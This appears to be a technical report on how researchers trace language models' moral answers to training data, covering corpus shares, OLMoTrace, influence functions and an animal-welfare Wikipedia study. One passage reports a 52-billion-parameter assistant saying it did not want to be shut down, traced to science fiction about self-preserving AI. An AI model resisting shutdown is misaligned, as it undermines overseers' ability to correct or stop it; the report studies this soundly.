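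No published audit appears to give the share of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or GiveWell's website in an open pretraining corpus. LessWrong's size is easier to estimate. *lesswrong 260509*, a collection from May 2026, contains about 157 million words, in posts averaging 1,324 words and 906,338 comments averaging 106. Harley-ml counts about 1.8 tokens per word in *lesswrong*, a smaller collection of posts, using the tokeniser of the older model GPT-2. At that rate, the whole site would come to about 280 million tokens. Much of this writing isn't about ethics, and some of it is too recent to be in existing corpora.

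300 million tokens is therefore a reasonable illustrative size for a large forum. Its text would make up 0.005% of a corpus of 6 trillion tokens. If the developer trained the model on that text four times as often as on other text, it would supply 1.2 billion tokens, or about 0.02%.

| Slice | Corpus | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers, seen twice | The Pile | 0.38% of bytes | Measured |
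| State media sites, 2013–2025 | English FineWeb | 0.19–0.6% of pages | Measured |
| Illustrative forum, seen once | 6 trillion tokens | 0.005% of tokens | Invented example |
| Illustrative forum, seen four times | 6 trillion tokens | 0.02% of tokens | Invented example |

These shares are small, but so is nearly every website's share of a broad crawl. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that even the largest site in C4 accounts for less than 0.05% of the corpus.

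### Why a small share can still matter

Most of a corpus has little to do with any particular moral question. Suppose a tenth of the illustrative forum, 30 million tokens, discusses how to choose between charities, and the whole corpus contains only 120 million tokens on the subject. The forum would make up 0.005% of the corpus but 25% of the relevant text. These figures are invented too, but they show how a small forum could have a large influence on answers to broad questions about giving like the one Trammell asked.

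The same effect has been measured across languages. Li and colleagues found that state media supplied 0.2% of the Chinese pages in their multilingual corpus but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, because there is so little other Uyghur text. A single figure for the whole corpus would not show this difference.

Experiments that add text also show that a small part of the training data can have a large effect. In the study by Tice and colleagues, documents about well-behaved AI made up roughly 1% of the tokens and greatly reduced misaligned choices. The result doesn't show that the illustrative forum's share of 0.005% would be enough, because 1% is 200 times that share and the documents addressed the tested behaviour directly. But it makes a slice hard to dismiss because of its size alone. A large share doesn't guarantee a large effect either, since other text may overlap with it.

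### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

OLMoTrace, a system by Liu and colleagues, searches all of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct's training data, 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, in about four and a half seconds for an average answer. It is this fast because infini-gram stores the corpus as an index sorted like a dictionary, with an entry starting at every position in the text. The system can then find a phrase in a few jumps through the index instead of scanning the whole corpus.

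1. The system finds each stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, and keeps the longest version of each match. A match can't run past the end of a sentence or line, or start or stop in the middle of a word.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest results, up to one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long matches and rare words. Three tokens that each make up a hundredth of the corpus score one in a million, while two tokens that each make up a hundred-thousandth score one in ten billion, so the shorter match ranks higher.
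3. For each remaining match, it retrieves up to ten passages from the training data. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges matches that overlap and passages that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the prompt and answer as a whole.

Even the top-ranked documents are often only loosely related to the answer. When an expert rated results for 98 conversations on a scale from 0 to 3, the first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. Liu and colleagues later adjusted the settings using ratings from GPT-4o, but the improvement was modest.

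The method also depends on exact wording. In a test on computer code, *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured how highly each system ranked a snippet's true source after the names in the code were changed. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points worse than the rival, because each changed name broke a long match into short pieces that many other programs also contained. Likewise, if a model learned a moral argument from an essay and restated it in new words, its output might share only common phrases with the essay.

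### What tracing found for moral answers

*One Model, Many Morals* (2025, revised 2026) is the largest study to use this method on moral questions. It covers 13 downloadable models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models judged whether actions were permissible in four sets of moral problems, two written in English, one in Chinese and one separately in each language. Their judgments usually agreed most with people's when the problems were in English. On the set written separately in each language, the agreement score was 0.75 for English, 0.63 for Spanish and 0.32 for Hindi.

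The explanations varied less than the judgments. The researchers had Llama-3.3-70B score how strongly each explanation from Qwen-3.5-27B relied on ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism received the most weight in every language except Hindi, with between 38% and 56% of the total. In Hindi, deontology received the most, with 38%. A human expert who scored 40 explanations in English and Hindi mostly agreed with Llama's scores, though less closely in Hindi.

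The wording of the prompts limits what this result shows about the model's own outlook. The Hindi prompt for one group of questions tells the model it is an expert in utilitarian ethics and asks which action is best for overall wellbeing. Other prompts describe deontology or virtue ethics. Part of the utilitarian score may therefore reflect the instructions. The scoring model also used a broad description of utilitarianism that included trying to minimise suffering, so an explanation that only mentioned avoiding harm could have been scored as partly utilitarian. The scores also measure the model's reasons rather than its verdicts.

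Qwen's training data isn't public, so the researchers switched to OLMo-2-32B to look for the source of moral answers. They traced 26,382 of its English responses and about 7,000 in other languages. More than 90% of the documents retrieved for the English responses came from a general web crawl, and most of the rest came from academic papers, Wikipedia and instruction data. The proportions differed by language, and the crawl supplied only 18% of the documents retrieved for Russian.

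The 90% figure doesn't separate everyday text from specialist moral writing, because the general crawl includes philosophy blogs and effective-altruist forums alongside shops and news sites. The pages that appeared most often for English responses included a textbook chapter on ethical management, an online debate about utilitarianism, a Christian pastor's blog and a LessWrong post defending consequentialism. The crawl also makes up most of the model's pretraining data, so even random matches would mostly come from it.

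More surprisingly, post-training documents were retrieved about fifty times as often as their number would suggest. They make up only about 0.05% of the documents in the model's training data but 2.8% of those retrieved for English. Pretraining supplied 96.4% and midtraining 0.8%. This could mean that post-training has a large influence on moral answers. *One Model, Many Morals* suggests that, more simply, the post-training documents may have been retrieved because their step-by-step explanations resemble the responses in style, wherever the moral ideas came from.

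### Why the researchers infer abstraction

*One Model, Many Morals* found that about 3.1% of the tokens in the English responses matched the retrieved text word for word, with similarly low figures for other languages. Very little of the matching text was in the decisions themselves. Responses that agreed with the human judgment had the same overlap as those that disagreed, and the retrieved pages came from a wide range of sources. The paper concludes that the model combines general ideas from many texts and does not repeat stored moral judgments. If it did repeat them, one would expect more overlap, especially in the responses that agreed with the human judgment.

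The 3.1% figure may understate the overlap, however, because OLMoTrace kept at most one match for every 20 tokens and may have dropped many others before the researchers calculated it. The main text describes 3.1% as a share of tokens, but the appendix calls it "span density", a term it also uses for the limit of 0.05 matches per token. If the figure counts matches per token, the share of matching text would be several times higher, because a match usually contains several tokens. The limit could also make the figures for all groups of responses more similar, which would make the comparison between correct and incorrect responses less informative.

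Even if the true overlap is low, that is evidence only against copying. A student who reads one book on utilitarianism and applies it to a new case will rarely reproduce a sentence from the book. A model could likewise learn from a small set of essays a way to compare outcomes, and express it in its own words. Overlap would also be low if the model had learned this from millions of ordinary pages, so tracing can't distinguish between these explanations.

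A match also doesn't show that a document affected the model. OLMo-2's responses matched the LessWrong post on consequentialism 4,729 times. Two addresses on the pastor's blog each matched 8,159 times, and two copies of an essay on the sociology of morality each matched 7,280 times. These identical totals suggest that the same few phrases, recurring across many responses, produced most of the matches. Phrases that name moral theories were also most common in responses to questions about those theories, so the model might have used the same words even if the LessWrong post had never been in its training data. To find out, a researcher would have to retrain the model without the post, or estimate the effect of removing the post by using the model's gradients, which measure how each training example changes the model's parameters.

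## How do influence functions estimate what a document contributed?

An *influence function* is a formula that estimates, without retraining, how a model would change if one training example counted for more or less. Retraining OLMo-2 without the LessWrong post on consequentialism would show whether the post affected its moral answers, but nobody can retrain a model once for each of several billion documents. An influence function instead uses the already trained model to compute a score for each document. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

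### From a missing document to a formula

The formula combines four quantities:

- **Training loss.** A model's parameters, written together as θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. The loss on a document z, written L(z, θ), is high when the model gives a low probability to the document's actual words. The training loss is the average over all N documents, J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). Training looks for the parameters θ₀ that make this average as small as possible.
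- **Gradient.** The gradient ∇L(z, θ) has one entry for each parameter, which gives how fast the loss on z rises as that parameter increases. At θ₀ the gradients of all the documents average to zero, because the documents that pull a parameter up balance those that pull it down.
- **Hessian.** The Hessian, H, is a table of how the average gradient changes as the parameters move, with one entry for each pair of parameters. High values mean that the training data hold the parameters firmly in place.
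- **Measured behaviour.** This is any single number f(θ) that changes smoothly with the parameters, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer.

Removing a document is an abrupt change, so the derivation starts with a gradual one. Suppose the developer gives document z a small extra weight ε, and training minimises

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

If ε is 0, nothing changes. If ε is −1/N, the new term cancels the document's share of the average, which amounts to leaving the document out. If ε is +1/N, the new term in effect adds a second copy of the document.

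Let θ(ε) be the best parameters for a given ε. The total gradient is zero at a minimum, so

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so the left side doesn't change as ε changes. Differentiating it with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ₀) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. Multiplying by it works like dividing by the curvature of the loss, so the same gradient moves a parameter further when the loss curves less along that parameter.

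Multiplying by −1/N gives the predicted shift in the parameters when the document is absent. The gradient of f then converts that shift into a change in behaviour:

**predicted change in f on removal = (1/N) ∇f(θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)**

(The raised T means that one multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products.)

We call this number the document's *removal score*. A negative score means the document had been raising f, since f would fall without it. Published scores don't all follow this convention. Grosse and colleagues score the effect of adding a document, which reverses the sign. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) scores the effect of removal but measures the loss on an answer, which falls as the answer's probability rises.

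### A case small enough to check by hand

For example, a model might have a single parameter, θ, and four training examples, the numbers 0, 0, 4 and 4. The loss on a number x is half the squared distance, ½(θ − x)², so training sets θ to the average of the examples, 2. The measured behaviour, f, is θ itself, so its gradient is 1.

The gradient of the loss is θ − x, which is −2 for each 4 and +2 for each 0. Every second derivative is 1, so H is 1. The removal score of one 4 is therefore ¼ × (−2) = −0.5. Actually removing it leaves 0, 0 and 4, whose average is 1.33, so the true shift is −0.67. The predicted effect of removing several examples is the sum of their scores.

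| Change to the data | Predicted shift in θ | True shift in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one 4 | −0.5 | −0.67 |
| Remove both 4s | −1 | −2 |
| Remove one 0 and one 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Add one more 4 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Add two more 4s | +1 | +0.67 |

The error comes from the Hessian, because the formula uses the curvature of the loss over all four original numbers, but only two remain once both 4s are removed. The 4s have a combined gradient of −4. Dividing that by four gives −1, while dividing it by two gives −2, the correct answer. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, call this correction a Newton approximation and show that it has no error in the parameters when the loss is quadratic, as it is here. However, every group of documents needs its own inverse Hessian.

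If a group supplies a fraction p of the numbers that determine θ, the true shift is 1/(1 − p) times the predicted one. That fraction can be much larger than the group's share of the whole dataset. Suppose the data also contain 999,996 numbers that affect only some other parameter. The two 4s are now 0.0002% of the data, but they are still half of the numbers that determine θ, so the predicted shift is still −1 and the true shift is still −2.

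This matters for small websites because one site can supply much of the text on a narrow topic. In the earlier invented example, a forum with 0.005% of a corpus supplied 25% of the text about choosing between charities. If a language model behaved like the toy model, removing the forum would have a third more effect than predicted by summing its documents' scores. Removing 90% of the text on that topic, from any mix of sites, would have ten times the predicted effect.

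The tendency also appears in real models, though less neatly. Koh and colleagues removed 1,700 groups of examples from each of five datasets and retrained simple classifiers. The summed scores usually had the right sign but were too small, and their analysis suggests that the shortfall is large when few similar examples remain. They also constructed cases in which the predicted and actual effects had opposite signs, so a summed score isn't a guaranteed minimum. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that a group's influence can be exponentially larger than the sum of its members' influences, so a slice with a low total may still have a large effect.

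Adding up scores assumes that each document contributes independently. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that this additivity comes from the straight-line approximation and isn't a property of retraining. They add a term for every pair of documents in a group to account for curvature in the measured behaviour. The term would not help in the toy case, where the measured behaviour is θ itself and has no curvature, so the prediction for removing both 4s would stay at −1.

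A group's total score can also hide the effects of its members. In the row where a 0 and a 4 are both removed, the total is zero because their scores are half a point each in opposite directions. In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) note that a group score near zero can mean that every member has a weak effect or that strong effects cancel. An effective-altruist forum contains attacks on utilitarianism as well as defences of it, so a total near zero would not show that the model had learned nothing from the forum. One would also have to look at the spread of the individual scores.

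### Why language models need approximations

The derivation assumes that training reaches a single best set of parameters. But developers stop training a language model before that point, and many sets of parameters may fit the data equally well, in which case H may have no usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with the Gauss–Newton Hessian, a related table that never has negative curvature, and add a constant, known as *damping*, to the curvature in every direction. Damping stabilizes the calculation but reduces the predicted effects. In the toy case, a damping constant of 1 would halve the score of each 4, from −0.5 to −0.25.

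With these replacements, the formula estimates how the finished model would change if the document's weight changed and the parameters readjusted, with a penalty for moving far from their original values. This differs somewhat from what would happen if a developer trained a new model without the document. Suppose an essay helped a model form the idea of impartial concern early in training, and the model later used that idea to learn from thousands of other pages. The formula could miss most of the essay's contribution. Grosse and colleagues expect their scores to miss large reorganisations of this kind.

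The calculation also takes a great deal of compute. The Hessian has an entry for each pair of parameters, so for a model with 8 billion parameters it has 64 billion billion entries. The gradients of the training documents are also demanding to compute. Grosse and colleagues estimated in 2023 that computing them for a whole corpus would cost as much as pretraining, which was then millions of dollars. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) gives these two obstacles as the reason earlier researchers had applied influence functions only to models with at most hundreds of millions of parameters.

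Multiplying ∇f by H⁻¹ first saves some computation, because a researcher has to do it only once for each question about the model's behaviour. Each document then requires only its own gradient and the dot product of that gradient with the stored result.

### EK-FAC, TrackStar and MAGIC

To handle the size of the Hessian, Grosse and colleagues used *EK-FAC* (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats the network's layers as independent and describes the curvature of each layer with two much smaller tables. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC stores about three million numbers instead, including corrections that bring the approximation closer to the measured curvature.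 Grosse and colleagues applied it only to the layers that process each token separately, which hold most of the parameters, and treated the rest of the network as fixed.

The researchers reduced the computation needed for the documents' gradients in two ways. First, they scored only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the question. This is quick, but like word-for-word tracing, it might miss a moral argument made in different words. Second, they compressed the gradients of many questions so that all of them could share one pass through unfiltered text. They searched at least 10 million sequences this way, which was still only part of the corpus.

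*TrackStar*, from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, can cover an entire pretraining corpus. For each passage, the method works as follows:

1. It computes the gradient and divides each entry by that entry's usual size, which the training software has already estimated.
2. It compresses the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the similarity between gradients.
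3. It applies an approximate Hessian, built from the compressed gradients, that also plays down features common to all the test questions, such as a shared template.
4. It scales the list to a length of one and multiplies it by the corresponding list for the question.

The compressed gradients of 365 million passages took up 87 terabytes, but researchers can reuse them for any number of later questions.

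The scaling in the last step keeps long, irrelevant passages with large gradients from dominating the results. It also discards the size of the gradient, so two passages that push the model in the same direction get the same score even if one has a gradient ten times as large. A TrackStar score is a cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1, and a positive score suggests that training on the passage would make the answer more probable. Adding up these scores doesn't predict how far the model's behaviour would shift if the passages were absent.

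*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does not use a Hessian. After training, it works backwards through every update and adds up how each document's weight affected the final behaviour. This gives the exact rate at which f changes with the document's weight, including any effect an early document had on later learning. Storing the model after every update would take far too much space. The software instead rebuilds each intermediate model when it is needed, starting from the last checkpoint saved before it and repeating the updates since then (*GUILD*, 2026).

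| Method | What a score means | What it needs | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | Estimated change in f if the finished model is adjusted for the document's weight | The finished model, an estimate of its curvature, and a gradient for each sequence | Models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters; at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens |
| TrackStar | Similarity between the corrected gradients of a passage and an answer | The finished model, estimates of usual gradient sizes, and a stored gradient for each passage | Models of up to 8 billion parameters; all 160 billion tokens of a web corpus |
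| MAGIC | Exact rate of change of f with the document's weight, over the whole training run | A training run that the researcher can repeat exactly | Fine-tuning of models with 125 million and 2 billion parameters |

MAGIC requires the researcher to fix the order of the data and the random starting values, so the result applies to one particular model. To learn about the training recipe in general, the researcher would average over several runs. The training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the weights of the documents. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting from a model that has already trained for a few hundred steps is often enough for this, but the scores then leave out everything the model learned before that point.

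MAGIC is exact only for small changes in weight. In the toy case, it would also give each 4 a score of −0.5 and predict a shift of −1 for removing the pair, because it extrapolates linearly from a small change in weight to complete removal. Its predictions were nearly perfect when Ilyas and Engstrom dropped a random 1% of the training data, and less accurate when they dropped 20%.

Measuring one behaviour with MAGIC costs about three to five times as much as training the model. At $2 an hour, each of Tice and colleagues' training runs would cost about $40,000. If the same ratio held for them, one MAGIC measurement would cost $120,000 to $200,000. Retraining once without a particular slice of the corpus would cost $40,000 and would directly test the effect of removing it. One MAGIC measurement scores every document in the corpus, so it could replace many retraining runs, but it would save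 money only for a researcher comparing more than three to five slices.

### Turning a moral disposition into a number

All three methods need a measured behaviour that changes smoothly with the parameters. A verdict doesn't, because a model that would refuse to push someone in front of a trolley goes on refusing until, at some point, its answer flips. The probabilities behind the verdict do change smoothly. For a dilemma with prompt x, a suitable measure is therefore

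m(x) = log p(consequentialist answer | x) − log p(deontological answer | x),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer after reading the prompt. A value of 0 means that the two answers are equally probable. With natural logarithms, a value of 1.1 means that the consequentialist answer is three times as probable, and a value of −1.1 means the reverse. The model's overall score, F, is the average of m(x) over many dilemmas and several wordings of each.

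Grosse and colleagues measured the log-probability of a single answer. Using the difference between two answers' log-probabilities removes many influences unrelated to ethics. For example, a document that taught the model to reply in complete sentences would make both answers more probable, so most of its effect would cancel. Sindlinger and colleagues use this kind of contrast to study grammar and facts. They compare a training sentence's influence on a correct test sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", with its influence on an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself".

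Moral answers are harder to match so closely. "Five lives outweigh one" and "nobody may use a person as a mere means" differ in vocabulary as well as in ethics. A news report containing the phrase "five lives" could make the consequentialist answer more probable without expressing any moral view. Longer answers are also less probable simply because they contain more words. Short verdicts of equal length, such as "yes" and "no", avoid most of these problems.

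Short verdicts have their own bias, since some models tend to answer yes whatever the question, as GPT-4o-mini did on the trolley problem. Reversing the wording of half the questions corrects for this. The next table uses invented figures for a model that answers yes twice as often as no under both wordings of the footbridge dilemma.

| Question | p(yes) | p(no) | Consequentialist answer | m(x) |
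|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it acceptable to push? | 0.40 | 0.20 | Yes | +0.69 |
| Is it wrong to push? | 0.40 | 0.20 | No | −0.69 |

The average is 0, so the measure correctly shows no leaning towards either theory. Someone who used only the question about acceptability would have called the model consequentialist, and might then have traced this apparent consequentialism to documents that merely make the word "yes" more probable.

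The choice of dilemmas matters as much as the wording, and the footbridge dilemma separates the theories better than the original trolley problem. Charity questions need a separate average that compares answers favouring the most cost-effective charity with answers favouring, say, a local one. Averaging the dilemmas and charity questions together would hide the difference between models' impartial charity advice and their reluctance to harm.

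Averaging also saves computation. The influence of a document on an average is the average of its influences on the separate prompts, so a researcher can combine the answers' gradients before looking at any training data. With 100 dilemmas in six wordings each, F depends on 1,200 log-probabilities. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that one backward pass of MAGIC can measure any weighted combination of such log-probabilities, so the whole set would take as much computation as a single answer. The paper tests its methods on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters. However, a single average can't show whether a document affected all the dilemmas slightly or a few of them strongly.

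A change in F need not change any verdict. If removing a slice lowered m(x) from 1.1 to 1.0 on every dilemma, the consequentialist answer would fall from about 3 times as probable as the deontological one to about 2.7 times, but would still be the more probable answer. Probabilities can also give different results from a model's considered answers, as *EvalMORAAL* found with survey questions. The scores of Grosse and colleagues apply to models before post-training. Grosse and colleagues interpret these scores as showing which text helped make a response available to later stages of training, which is different from explaining why the finished assistant gave that response.

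### Adding up scores by slice

Single documents usually have very small effects. An influence of 1 means that adding a sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. For eight questions that Grosse and colleagues put to their largest model, no sequence had an influence above 1, and values above 0.1 were rare. It therefore makes more sense to study whole slices of the data, such as a forum or a collection of philosophy papers. Adding up the removal scores of all the documents in a slice gives the predicted change in F if a developer left the slice out.

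A researcher could score every sequence in a small slice of the corpus. The illustrative forum of 300 million tokens would fill about 586,000 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 6% of the number that Grosse and colleagues searched. Random sampling would again work badly, because 10 million sequences from the whole corpus would include only about 500 from the forum.

Any 300 million tokens of English would move F a little, so the researcher needs to compare the forum's total with totals for other text. To do this, the researcher can draw many random sets of documents from the rest of the corpus, each with as many tokens as the forum, and add up the scores in each set. In an invented example, the forum's total is −0.08 and the totals for 1,000 random sets all fall between −0.03 and +0.03. The forum would then have pushed the model towards consequentialist answers more than any of the random sets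 did. If the forum's total were −0.02, it would fall within the range of the random sets, and its effect could not be distinguished from that of other text.

Random text is only the simplest comparison. The matched documents should also be similar in length to the forum's, because Chang and colleagues found that long passages tend to have large gradients even when they are irrelevant. A forum might also stand out from random web pages just because it is full of arguments. Comparing it with forums on other subjects would test for this, and comparing it with an equal amount of deontological or religious ethics would test whether the moral view itself matters. With TrackStar, a researcher could compare the average similarity of the forum's passages with that of the matched text, but couldn't treat the total as a predicted change in F.

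*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues, 2026) compared 26 subject areas using 100 examples from each at every stage of training, so that common subjects would not dominate the results. It measured how far each example moved a model towards its final parameters, not how the example affected any particular behaviour. Literature had relatively high influence early in training, and science and technology had more influence later. EK-FAC and TrackStar use only the finished model, so they could underrate documents that had most of their effect early on.

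Size-matching doesn't solve the problem of overlapping sources. Because the scores add up, the predicted effect of removing both a philosophy collection and an effective-altruist forum is always the sum of the predicted effects of removing each alone. In the invented example with slices A and B, even scores that perfectly predicted the effect of removing each slice alone would predict a joint effect of two points instead of ten.

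## What have influence scores shown about moral content, and can they be trusted?

The nearest anyone seems to have come to scoring effective-altruist writing is a study of animal-welfare text on Wikipedia. A loose group of volunteers, the Pro-Animal Wikipedians, adds sourced passages about the treatment of animals to articles on subjects such as restaurant chains, supermarkets and politicians. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, examined 125 of these edits across 115 pages and concluded that they measurably shape how language models handle animal welfare. (Gnauck belongs to the group, and the paper discloses that its authors have ties to animal-welfare research organisations.)

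### Three tests of 125 Wikipedia edits

One test used TrackStar, which scores a passage by how closely its gradient resembles that of a question. Brazilek and colleagues paired each of 36 passages about animal welfare with a passage on another subject, such as company history, from the same article. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to rank the 72 passages for each of 80 questions about animal welfare. The animal-welfare passages filled 68% of the top five places, compared with 50% expected by chance. For 90 other questions about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, they filled 52%.

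For a second test, the researchers fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 118 passages from the edits and 118 random passages from Wikipedia. They used MAGIC to estimate how much each passage had changed the model's loss on the questions, and repeated this with the training passages in five different random orders. Each time, the ten most influential passages for the animal-welfare questions all came from the edits, compared with four to six of the ten for the other questions. The researchers also checked MAGIC's predictions by leaving out each of five subsets of the passages in turn. In all ten runs, MAGIC ranked the subsets correctly by effect. A random ranking of five subsets would be correct about once in 120 runs, so the scores described this fine-tuning accurately.

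Finally, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of the small model on the edits and another on the random passages, then compared the two copies' *perplexity*, a measure of prediction error. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| Llama 3.2 1B | Perplexity on animal-welfare passages | Perplexity on random passages |
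|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 11.9 | 15.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Fine-tuned on random passages | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Each copy became better at predicting its own kind of text and slightly worse at predicting the other kind. The abstract describes the animal-welfare text as held out from training, but the methods section describes testing both copies on the two sets of passages used for training. If the methods section is right, some of the improvement may come from memorisation.

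The choice of comparison text is a bigger problem for anyone interested in moral views, because none of the tests compared the edits with animal-welfare writing by other people. An egg producer's press release arguing that its cages are humane would also contain the words that make questions about hens easier to predict. It might have scored as highly as the volunteers' passages while pushing readers the other way. The results therefore show that text about animal welfare affects predictions about animal welfare, but not whether the volunteers' point of view had any effect. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using other animal-welfare text as a control in future work.

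They also acknowledge that they measured prediction, not what a chatbot says in conversation. They did not ask any model whether it is wrong to keep hens in cages. The edits that most consistently ranked highest gave specific, dated details, such as a supermarket's promise to sell only cage-free eggs by 2027. Scorecard ratings and brief statements of a politician's position did not consistently rank near the top. This pattern fits a model learning facts about companies better than one learning concern for animals.

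None of the tests altered pretraining either. TrackStar can score any passage, including one that the model was not trained on, so the 68% result would not show that the edits had affected Llama 3.1 even if they were in its training data. The other two tests fine-tuned a finished model on a tiny collection. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of how the wording of training documents changes models' reasoning about animals, cites the Wikipedia study as evidence that the edits causally influence models' predictions. That is accurate for a model fine-tuned on the edits, but Brazilek and colleagues also argue that the edits have already influenced the leading commercial models.

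The Wikipedia study argues that moving from its experiment to a commercial model dilutes the effect by a factor of only two to five. It compares a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, roughly what it says the small Llama model trained on, with one of 15 trillion, and allows for developers repeating Wikipedia about nine times. But the effects it measured came from fine-tuning on 236 passages, half of which were edits. If each of the 118 edited passages has 500 tokens, nine repetitions would supply about 531,000 tokens, or 0.0000035% of 15 trillion. That share is around 14 million times smaller than the edited passages' share of the fine-tuning data. A small share can still have a large effect, as the experiments of Tice and colleagues suggest, but nothing in the Wikipedia study supports a dilution factor as low as two to five.

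### Scores for real pretraining text

Grosse and colleagues scored real pretraining text, and some of their questions touched on values. When someone brought up shutting it down, their 52-billion-parameter assistant replied that it enjoyed living and learning and did not want to be shut down. The most influential text for this reply was largely science fiction in which an AI behaves like a living thing and often wants to preserve itself. For a question about the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which a powerful AI pursues a trivial goal at humanity's expense, nearly all the top text came from articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Effective altruists write a great deal about those risks, but the question was about a scenario that such articles discuss, so the ranking may reflect a shared topic more than a shared outlook. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top text was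 mostly unrelated to the questions and merely shared some tokens with them.

The largest open study of this kind, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to everyday moral judgment. It used TrackStar to examine which kinds of writing in Olmo 3's training corpus support social reasoning, which Ai2 says includes interpreting "everyday moral choices" (*How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, 2026). Scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so the researchers sorted the corpus into 576 categories (24 topics by 24 formats), sampled about 10,000 documents from each, and averaged the scores within each.

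They did this for four multiple-choice tests: SocialIQA, which tests social reasoning, and three others covering science reasoning, scientific knowledge and social-science knowledge. The last three had similar influence profiles, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 across the 576 categories. SocialIQA's profile correlated with theirs at only 0.06 to 0.22. SocialIQA depended more on literature, writing about social life, and question-and-answer threads, while the other tests depended more on explanatory writing such as technical documentation.

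Matlin and colleagues then made the model "unlearn" the most influential documents by training it further to undo what it had learned from them. In a typical comparison, this lowered the SocialIQA score by 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning random documents on the same topics. The difference was close to zero on two of the other tests, and on the science-reasoning test, unlearning the random documents lowered the score slightly more. So the influence scores identified text that had a modest effect on one of the four abilities tested.

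If moral judgments resemble social reasoning, they may depend more on stories and advice columns than on essays in moral philosophy. That is only a hypothesis, because SocialIQA doesn't test whether a model favours consequences over duties, and none of the categories isolates moral philosophy or effective altruism. The averages also measure influence per document, and the largest category in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, so a small category with a high average could have contributed little in total. Even with sampling, the project took about 37,000 processor-hours, nearly twice as many as one of Tice and colleagues' training runs.

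### Do the scores find the right text?

A direct way to check an influence method is to use it on something whose source is already known. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small models twice, once on a full corpus and once after removing every sentence they could find with a certain property, such as a grammatical construction. If only the model that had seen those sentences learned the property, they could treat those sentences as its source. They then counted how many of the ten sentences with the highest influence scores, out of a sample of about 5 million, had the property.

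Removing the relevant sentences from the training data had a large effect on some grammar tests. The word "anymore", for example, usually needs a negative, so "I'm not playing anymore" is standard English and "I'm playing anymore" mostly isn't. On pairs like this, the largest model chose the standard sentence 86% of the time when trained with the relevant sentences and 54% of the time without them. Guessing would give 50%.

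Facts were harder to remove. The researchers tested 3,221 facts that link two names, such as a country and its capital, each with reasonable support in Wikipedia. For each fact the full model had learned, they deleted the sentences containing both names, and often those containing only the rarer name. Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model answered about 660 of the questions correctly, and the filtered model lost 261 of those answers, so about 400 facts survived the deletion of their most obvious sources. Some answers improved. For example, deleting sentences about Warsaw could remove it as a rival answer, so that the model chose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

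Sindlinger and colleagues ran the influence test only on what the filtered model had failed to learn. They compared TrackStar with K-FAC, a version of EK-FAC without its final correction, and with GradSim, which compares gradients and ignores curvature. They also used BM25, a standard keyword search method that ranks sentences by the distinctive words they share with the question.

| What the model learned | Highest share of target sentences in the top ten | Best influence method | Keyword search |
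|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% | K-FAC | Lower |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | Up to 51% | K-FAC | About the same |
| "Not playing anymore", not "playing anymore" | Up to 51% | K-FAC | Lower |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "herself" | 30% | K-FAC | 100% |
| Facts, from a corpus of openly licensed text | 35% | TrackStar | Lower |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% | TrackStar | Lower |

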